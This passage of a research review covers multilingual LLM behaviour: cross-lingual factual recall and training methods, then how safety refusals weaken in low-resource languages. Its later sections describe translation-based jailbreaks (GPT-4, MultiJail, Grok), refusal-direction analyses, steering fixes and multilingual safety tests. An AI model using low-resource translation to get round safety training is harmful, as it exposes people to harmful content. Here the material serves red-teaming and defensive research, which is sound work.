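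Results for local facts differ somewhat. On ECLeKTic, using a fixed set of languages raised the English figure from 75.0% to 78.6%, but letting the model choose languages by origin raised it to 83.9%. The benefit was smaller when the model had to settle on one answer. It scored 53.9% with thirteen attempts in English and 57.8% with thirteen origin-aware paths. With 384 questions and standard errors of about 2.5 points, the true difference could be close to zero or twice the measured 3.9 points.

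Working in several languages also made answers more consistent. Using one path per language raised the agreement between answers to the same CLIKE question in two languages from 49.8% to 74.1%. Part of this increase must come from higher accuracy.

To separate the two effects, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was correct. They then applied each group's agreement rate under plain questioning to the new mix of groups. This predicted 68.1% agreement, so 6 points of the increase did not come from accuracy. One likely reason is that all versions of a question went through the same set of languages, so the model chose from similar lists of answers each time. This would make its wrong answers agree more often too.

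### Picking the right answer out of thirteen

An evaluator can't treat the "any answer" figures as a measure of what a model knows, because more tries give the model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten has about a 75% chance of at least one correct answer in thirteen tries. Changing languages may raise that chance by making the guesses more varied. Diskind and colleagues warn that these figures may be too optimistic.

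The right answer also has to be picked out from the answers produced, without an answer key. On ECLeKTic, at least one of thirteen origin-aware paths was correct for 81.7% of questions, but the final answer was correct for only 59.3%. On CLIKE, the figures were 85.7% and 75.0%.

Working in more languages doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Diskind and colleagues also had the model predict the three most useful languages for each question. On ECLeKTic, at least one of these three languages led to a correct answer for 64.5% of questions, compared with 79.3% with the full set of languages. Yet final accuracy was 54.8% with three languages and 54.0% with the full set. The additional languages produced many more correct answers, but also more wrong ones to choose between.

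A model then read all the answers and chose a final one, either by picking the most frequent or by weighing them after a reminder that the majority could be wrong. The reminder raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by less than a point, though it might be expected to help with local facts, since the correct answer may appear in only one or two languages.

Gekhman and colleagues found a similar problem in English with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models answered each question 1,000 times, at least one answer was correct for 44.3% of the questions, but the most common answer was correct for only 22.0%. Always taking the most likely next token produced a correct answer for 21.2%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers among the 1,000 were guesses.

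They also propose a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on which answer a model happens to give. It uses a score for each possible answer and asks how often the right answers outrank the wrong ones:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three of these pairs when ranked by probability, and in all eight when ranked by a classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

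Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities. Measured by the internal score, models had 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% more in Llama 3 8B to 57% more in Gemma 2 9B.

The classifier chose correctly from the 1,000 answers 23.7% of the time, only slightly better than a vote. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, the classifier's accuracy rose to 32.0%. Working in another language is one way to get such an answer onto the list, but they did not test this. Their classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators seldom have.

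### Why voting in one language helped so little

On CLIKE, choosing the most common of thirteen answers in the question's language did no better than one reasoned answer. If a model's wrong answers come mainly from response variance, as Piratla and colleagues argue, choosing the most common answer should have corrected many of them.

The voting method may partly explain this. A model read the thirteen answers and reported the most frequent one, so it could have miscounted or treated two spellings of a name as different answers. Another way of combining the same answers, labelled "naive" in the results, scored 64.0%, which is about 3 points above the vote but only 2 points above a single answer.

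The datasets also test different facts. On ECLeKTic, thirteen answers in the question's language did help, raising accuracy from 44.6% to 50.6%, although there the model weighed the answers instead of counting them. Piratla and colleagues based much of their case on this dataset, and on its questions about years, they too found that accuracy in the target languages rose with more samples. When the model is wrong on CLIKE, it may more often prefer the same wrong answer each time.

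Piratla and colleagues mainly measured agreement between languages, not accuracy, which is perhaps the most important difference. A vote makes answers more stable, but it improves accuracy only if the correct answer is usually the most common one.

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, and its errors on any given question are always the same wrong answer. Taking one answer per question gives an accuracy of 50%. A majority vote among thirteen answers is right about 77% of the time on the first half and 23% on the second, so voting greatly reduces variance but leaves average accuracy at 50%.

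The results on CLIKE are therefore consistent with the variance account, but they limit what it can explain. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples in the same language only makes the error more stable. Switching to another language may help by changing which answer is most likely.

### Training models to recall facts across languages

Working through several languages takes extra computation for every question. Developers could instead train a model to give the same correct answer in every language. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this.

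They built a dataset of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, each with a multiple-choice question in the same 12 languages, including English, Chinese, Bengali and Swahili. They held back 2,039 facts for testing. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. OLMo 2 had already been trained mostly on English text, and Qwen 2.5 on a more multilingual mix.

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the correct answers in each language.
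- DCO trains it to distribute its probability over the possible answers in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's own behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model tries to answer each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that earn a higher reward than the others.

Von Rad and colleagues adapted GRPO to reward answers that are correct in every language. Each attempt covers all 12 languages, and its score is the total across them. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and an answer that isn't among the options loses half a point. If all 12 answers are correct, the model gets a bonus point. The method compares rewards across languages as well as attempts, so training concentrates on facts that the model gets right in some languages but not in others.

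The table shows the starting scores and how many points each method added or removed. The first column is accuracy on PolyFact's test questions in the nine high-resource languages. The second is the share of facts the model got right in all 12 languages. The third is accuracy on KLAR in seven of the languages used for training. KLAR is a separate test in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list.

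| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | KLAR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 before training | 46.7% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 before training | 54.2% | 5.3% | 47.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
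| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

No method is best overall because each improves a different skill. Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest gains on PolyFact's own questions, but these carried over poorly to free-form answers. Von Rad and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the multiple-choice format rather than gaining better access to facts. DCO improved consistency the most but did not improve Qwen's free-form answers. They suggest that DCO mainly shifts probability among answers the model can already reach, which helps less when there is no list to choose from.

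The best method for free-form answers depended on the model. CM-Align worked best for OLMo 2, whose English is much stronger than its other languages and so makes a good standard. GRPO worked better for Qwen 2.5, which relies less on English, and also raised that model's KLAR accuracy by 8.2 points in ten languages not used in training.

Von Rad and colleagues removed KLAR test items that overlapped with the training facts, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers during this training. Many of the new correct answers probably came from facts the models had already learned. Some of the gain may also come from learning to give a short answer in the right language.

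By contrast, training on more translated text lowered accuracy. Before applying the other methods, von Rad and colleagues continued pretraining both models on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly from TED talks. On its own, this reduced KLAR accuracy by 7.5 points in OLMo 2 and 8.8 points in Qwen 2.5. The talks train a model to match sentences across languages, but they contain few of the facts that KLAR tests, and the additional training may have disrupted what the models had already learned.

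Even in the best result for consistency, Qwen 2.5 trained with DCO got only about 12% of the PolyFact test facts right in all 12 languages, while its accuracy in the high-resource languages was 59%.

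## Why did early safety-trained models refuse less often in low-resource languages?

Early safety training carried over between languages about as unevenly as factual recall does. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that GPT-4 answered about 1% of harmful requests in English, but 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages.

The 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four languages. In a single language, GPT-4 answered 35% of the requests on average, refused 21%, and gave unusable replies to most of the rest, such as repeated phrases or a translation of the request. If the results in the four languages had been independent, GPT-4 would have answered about 84% of the requests in at least one language, so pooling alone can raise the figure from 35% to 79%.

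The refusal gap overstates the actual harm because some of the replies are unusable. The average refusal rate was 78 points lower in low-resource languages than in English, but the rate of usable answers was only 34 points higher.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test built from 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages. The nine were divided equally into high-, medium- and low-resource groups by their share of Common Crawl. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave unsafe replies.

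| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Unsafe replies were about three times as common in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 6% of requests in the average non-English language. Pooling the nine languages again gives a much higher figure, with 27% of requests getting an unsafe reply in at least one of them. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the results, because ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was about the same with human translations (10.2%) as with machine translations (11.2%).

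### Ability spread further than safety training

Safety training uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and most of them are in English. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) notes that the model's improved abilities, though usually measured in English, also appear in many other languages. Deng and colleagues argue that safety training did not extend as far across languages. A model could therefore understand a harmful request in Bengali and write a useful answer without having learned to refuse such requests in that language.

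Yong and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model's abilities extend to situations its safety training does not reach. GPT-4 still refused most harmful requests in languages such as Italian and Chinese, so the mismatch was only partial. *All Languages Matter* (2023) suggests that most of the safety work on ChatGPT was in English and that only some of it carried over to other languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pretraining.

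If missing safety examples are the cause, adding some should help. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translate them into the nine other languages. After training on the resulting 500 examples, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. This fits the explanation, but showing that the extra languages made the difference would require a comparison with 500 new examples in English alone. A larger share of safety examples made the model safer but lowered its scores on general tests.

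Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) write in *How I Aligned Your Model* that safety data still centres on English. They found that adding multilingual examples improves safety in other languages. One obstacle is that models often refuse to translate the harmful requests needed for this training.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

Uneven training explains why refusal might fail, but not what goes wrong inside the model. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the harm, or may have recognised it but still not refused. Both failures produce the same output, just as a wrong answer to a factual question can come from a missing fact or a failure to recall it. The first failure requires training the model to recognise harm in Swahili, while the second might need only a small adjustment.

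Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in 23 languages, of which ten were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
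|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

On average, the refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The rate for harmless requests stayed low, although it was higher in low-resource languages, at 10% compared with about 1%. Much of that difference came from Yoruba, and excluding Yoruba would lower the 10% figure to 6.5%.

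GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, with instructions to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals. Not all of the 56% of replies to harmful requests in low-resource languages that it classified as non-refusals were therefore useful answers. When people checked 600 replies in these languages, they agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5%. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled the reply a refusal and the person had not, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

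### Reading a harmfulness score

Aziz and colleagues took the list of numbers that one of the model's middle layers produces for the last token of a request. They averaged these lists over harmful requests and again over harmless ones, using the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that points from harmless to harmful:

direction = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests), scaled to length 1

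To score a new request, they multiplied each number in its list by the matching number in the direction and added the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and the averages differed by 30 in the first and 40 in the second. This difference has length 50, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A request with the list (65, 70) scores 0.6 × 65 + 0.8 × 70 = 95.

The researchers measured how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In most languages the AUC was above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above 0.5. Some languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, so the models' internal activity carried information about harm in many cases where they didn't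 refuse.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a language drops by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but fewer requests score high enough for the model to refuse them. The table gives invented scores for six requests in a high-resource language and in a low-resource one, where every score is 25 points lower. In this example, the model refuses any request that scores above 65.

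| Request | High-resource score | Reply | Low-resource score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 95 | Refuses | 70 | Refuses |
| Harmful B | 85 | Refuses | 60 | Answers |
| Harmful C | 75 | Refuses | 50 | Answers |
| Harmless D | 45 | Answers | 20 | Answers |
| Harmless E | 35 | Answers | 10 | Answers |
| Harmless F | 25 | Answers | 0 | Answers |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But the model refuses all three harmful requests in the high-resource language and only one of three in the low-resource language. With a threshold of 30, it would refuse all three in the low-resource language and no harmless ones. The same threshold would make it refuse two harmless requests in the high-resource language, so each language needs its own threshold.

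Real models don't apply a single cut-off. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average in all three models, and in some cases were also harder to separate from harmless ones. To test whether the lower scores affect refusal, they strengthened the harmfulness signal inside Qwen while it processed harmful requests. Refusals became more common in low-resource languages, but reaching the highest refusal rate took a larger boost there than in high-resource languages. This is better evidence that the model uses the signal than the AUC alone, which shows only that researchers can read it.

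### How much refusal recalibration restores

Aziz and colleagues then built a small classifier that labels each request as harmful or harmless. It uses ten related directions instead of one, all taken from the high-resource languages. They set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal as the model writes its reply, without changing the model's weights.

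In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. This closed about half of the gap with the high-resource languages. The models' scores on a general multilingual exam barely changed.

The rise in refusals means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. With a competing method given the same examples, the model refused 53% of harmless requests. The researchers therefore also measured selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table shows selectivity in percentage points for the low-resource languages.

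| Model | Unmodified | Calibrated on high-resource languages only | With 64 examples from the language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma achieved most of their improvement without any examples from the low-resource language. Llama's selectivity fell without those examples but rose well above its starting point when they were included. The Llama result fits the shifted-threshold explanation particularly well, since a threshold set using other languages made the model worse.

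The models failed in different ways on the requests that still got through. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures happened because the classifier didn't label the request harmful. In Qwen, 68% happened even though the classifier had labelled the request harmful and the method had strengthened the signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. Moving the threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's failures but not most of Qwen's. In Qwen, something after the harmfulness signal also seems to go wrong.

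The paper's title flatly contrasts action with representation, and therefore overstates the results. The text claims more carefully that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. It is also uncertain how far this applies to the 2023 version of GPT-4, because outside researchers could not read its internal activity.

### Do languages share one refusal direction?

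Before this study, the leading explanation was that models represent harm poorly in languages other than English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had found both strong sharing between languages and signs of weak recognition. (The study that followed factual answers through the layers of Llama 2 is a different paper by another Wang and colleagues.)

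The researchers computed a refusal direction for each of 14 languages in much the same way, by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The directions were nearly parallel across languages, and strengthening the English direction also increased refusal in other languages. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal of harmful requests rose to 100% in most languages, but only from 42% to 72% in Yoruba, the exception throughout the study. The models apparently use much the same mechanism to refuse in German, Chinese and Thai as in English, just as they share much of their representation of facts across languages.

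The researchers attributed the refusal gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from others of its own kind with its distance from requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two groups are compact and well separated, and one near 0 means they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

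But these scores predicted refusal poorly. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it refused 17% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 96% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the groups are poorly separated.

The silhouette score and the AUC also measure different things. A silhouette score depends on the distances between requests, which reflect differences in topic and wording as well as in harm. The AUC that Aziz and colleagues used depends only on the order of requests along one direction. Two groups can therefore overlap a good deal overall and still be in nearly the right order along that direction.

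Wang and colleagues found that the harmful requests their models answered lay between the clearly harmful and the clearly harmless ones. They took this as a sign that the models could not classify these requests decisively. A downward shift in harmfulness scores would also put the requests between the two groups, so the two studies agree on this point.

Ivanova (2026) pointed out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. She tested Qwen2.5 14B in three others, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate after she strengthened the English refusal direction.

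| Language | Harmful requests refused | Silhouette score | Refused with a stronger English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 75% | 0.169 | 99% |
| Tajik | 8% | 0.065 | 57% |
| Bashkir | 12% | 0.046 | 59% |

The extent of sharing varied by language. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one, and each influenced refusal in the other language. In the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The directions she derived from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably influence refusal in any of the four languages, including their own.

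Here the separation scores roughly follow the refusal rates, which supports the view that the model recognises harm poorly in Bashkir and Tajik. The last column is consistent with this, because strengthening the refusal direction for every request shows only that the model can refuse in Tajik, not that it can tell which requests to refuse.

The other explanation remains possible because the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most closely in layers 35 to 40, rather than in layer 30, where Ivanova measured the others. In Tajik, the closest match came earlier, around layers 20 to 25. Some information about harm may therefore be present in layers where it doesn't trigger refusal. Ivanova tested only one model and used translations from Google. She checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, which are related to some of these languages, and was least confident about Bashkir.

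*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) found even less sharing in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measured how far a harmful request in each language moves a model's internal state along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the shift caused by a harmful request in English. For literal translations, the shift was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

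Oppong and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act, in which the models understand the requests but the understanding doesn't reach the refusal mechanism. Mistral, for example, complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But native speakers also found weak understanding, repetition and corrupted text in many of the replies, and the internal measurements are only correlations. The weak signal could equally mean that the models failed to recognise the harm. These results are hard to reconcile with the high AUCs reported by Aziz and colleagues, whose languages included Amharic and Swahili. The two studies used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues measured only the English direction, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages.

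### Harmless requests that look harmful

The choice of harmless requests may explain part of the disagreement. Aziz and colleagues compared openly harmful requests with ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects. A model could separate the two by topic or alarming words rather than by whether a request is harmful.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity on English requests, then applied it to nine other languages. With ordinary harmless requests, the AUC was at least 0.97 in every language. They repeated the comparison with harmless requests worded like harmful ones (an invented example is "How do I kill a frozen computer program?"). The AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 in the three high-resource languages but fell to between 0.56 and 0.79 in the three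 low-resource ones. Results were similar for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

Request length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 in the easier comparison, but 0.53, close to chance, with the lookalikes.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. They add, fairly, that moving a threshold can restore refusals even when the underlying signal is weak, so the successful repair by Aziz and colleagues doesn't prove that the signal is intact. Aziz and colleagues also checked for needless refusals using ordinary harmless requests, so their repaired models might refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

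Translation errors could produce the same pattern, because one wrong word can make a request that only looks harmful actually harmful. For example, if a translator used the word for killing a person, the question about killing a computer program would become nonsense or a threat. To check for this, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The match was about equally close for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation overall therefore can't explain the whole difference, though the measure compares strings of letters and could easily miss one crucial word.

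How the model splits words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen needs about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and this fragmentation could weaken the signal. When the analysis accounted for both translation quality and token count, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only nine languages, it's difficult to separate these causes. The paper also describes its harmful and harmless sets inconsistently, which makes the exact figures harder to trust.

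The most plausible explanation is that these models detect blatant harm in many low-resource languages, but often too weakly to trigger a refusal, and are much worse at finer distinctions. However, a classifier trained only on English can also fail in Amharic because the model represents harm differently in that language. Testing this would require training a classifier on harmful Amharic requests and similar but harmless ones, both written by native speakers.

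## Do current models still refuse less often outside English?

Some recent models are more likely to answer a harmful request in English than in other languages, the opposite of what researchers found in 2023. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this reversal in 22 of 61 configurations, each consisting of one model at one randomness setting. The researchers gave each configuration the 315 requests from MultiJail, the test by Deng and colleagues, ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million replies. Most of the models were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

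The table shows the range of failure rates in each family and how many configurations failed most often in English. The failure rate is the share of requests across all ten languages that got an unsafe reply.

| Family | Failure rate | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
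| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

xAI's Grok accounts for 16 of the 22 configurations that did worst in English. Only six of the other 45 configurations (13%) did worst in English. The 16 Grok configurations come from just two models, each tested with reasoning on and off at four randomness settings. With reasoning off, Grok gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in its safest language. With reasoning on, the figures were 10.0% and 6.8%, so reasoning made a bigger difference than language did.

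On a second multilingual test, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. The number was the same as on the first test, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones, which means that a model's weakest language can depend on which requests researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues still take the result as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to one test. They can't yet explain the reversal, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

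### Splitting a failure into its causes

A failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the request or the language is responsible. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the students are model configurations, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The formulas are:

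margin = (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)

chance of a safe reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × margin))

- θ is the configuration's general robustness.
- δ adjusts that robustness for a particular language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English, meaning how hard it is to respond safely.
- γ is the extra difficulty of a language, the same for every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language.
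- α is how sharply a request separates robust configurations from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so they measure differences from English.

Suppose α is 1, a model has a robustness of 3, and a request has a difficulty of 1. The margin is 2, and the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If the request is 1.5 harder in another language (τ = 1.5), the margin falls to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. For a more robust model with a margin of 4, the chance would fall only from 98% to 92%. The same added difficulty can therefore produce a large gap between languages in a weak model and a barely visible one in a strong model.

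Many combinations of γ and τ could explain the same replies. To tell them apart, the researchers used the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages as a reference, and kept the other τ values near zero unless the replies gave clear evidence against this. The split is approximate. In a simulation that resembled their data, where half the requests were harder or easier in particular languages, 27% of the reference requests were wrongly included.

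In the two lowest-resource languages, 34% and 44% of the other 275 requests were harder than in English, compared with 17–27% in the remaining seven. The largest τ values were mostly for requests about physical crimes, such as those involving theft and weapons. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of it was specific to individual requests. Response variance was also higher in low-resource languages.

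The full model predicted unseen replies with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 without τ. For a model family missing from the data, however, it did slightly worse than looking up how often other models had answered each request safely in each language (0.83 against 0.86). The τ values therefore help describe the tested models but are less useful for predicting how a new developer's model will behave.

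### Mistranslated and misunderstood requests

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for some of the most extreme values. Native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of all 315 requests and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. The 50 highest τ values in these languages included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, the slang name for a crime had become an everyday action. A model that answers the mistranslated request may be doing nothing wrong, but its reply can still be graded as unsafe.

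Some requests in MultiJail are hardly harmful even in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless based on their wording, including a question about how to protect a credit card from criminals. Many configurations fail on only 3–6% of requests, so these 45 could easily affect the ranking.

The measured failure rate also depends on which model grades the replies. GPT-5.2 was the grader, and its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 93–97% of a sample of 300. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced it as grader for GPT-4o mini's replies, the failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Differences of two or three percentage points between families are therefore not very informative.

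A model might also seem safer in a low-resource language because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having another model flag replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged about 2% of replies in the three low-resource languages. Without these replies, Grok's failure rate was still 22.3% in English and between 12.5% and 16.1% in the low-resource languages. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of Grok's reversal, although the check counted even poor replies as genuine if they engaged with the content.

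### Government tests in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the more familiar pattern, from an exercise first published in June 2025. Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions (jailbreaking).

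Human graders counted a reply as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but the institutes did not say which model was which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15% of it. The shortfall also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages.

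The gap depended heavily on the type of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, and at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. The models otherwise did better in English, but on privacy they did worse in English than in other languages. English trailed the best-scoring language by about 8 points in one model and 14 in the other.

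The institutes also had a third model judge the replies. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The figure was 5% or less in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili. The rate of disagreement therefore didn't simply follow how much training text a language has.

The judge and the human graders disagreed most often over replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted and the human graders did not. In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreement was as large as the biggest gaps between English and other languages, so a test graded only by this judge could have hidden a real gap or produced a false one.

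Refusals also vary in style across languages. Vij and colleagues report that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A grader that looks only for explicit refusals would undercount refusals in these languages. Laws also differ between countries. One prompt about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot was not a valid test for the Canadian graders, because his copyright had already expired in Canada.

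The results come from a single run per language and a few graders, and both models are now old. The results are therefore better evidence about how to run such a test than about how current models behave.

### When a missing refusal is not an answer

The largest recent gaps come from small open models in low-resource languages, but most of the replies that cause them are useless rather than harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four such models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and on 50 harmless requests in Somali. The table shows the results as percentages.

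| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Helpful on harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 | 2 |

The refusal gap ranged from 40 to 93 points, but compliance rose by at most 12 points. "Unclear" replies were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Only nine of the 30 Somali replies that counted as compliance were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. This is because the other models could barely give a useful answer in Somali, even to harmless requests.

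Whether Aya looks less safe in Somali than in English depends on how we count its replies. It refused 78 percentage points less often in Somali, but it also complied less often, with 4% of requests compared with 17% in English. If we leave out the unclear replies, it complied in four of nine Somali cases (44%), which makes Somali look worse again, though nine replies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

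Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Because of its safety training, it declined to classify 34 of the 800 replies, so he labelled those himself. He also checked 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them, but he could see each label while assessing the reply.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reply in ten African languages and calls it "incidental non-assistance". A model fails to help with a harmful request because its writing breaks down, and an evaluator can mistake this for a refusal. Poor language skills then make the model look safer, the opposite of their effect on Dahir's refusal rates.

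Their test uses harmful and harmless requests set in local situations, which native speakers checked for realism. A model judge gave each reply two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it handled the risk and one for the quality of its language. The table gives the scores for six of the ten models.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
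|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
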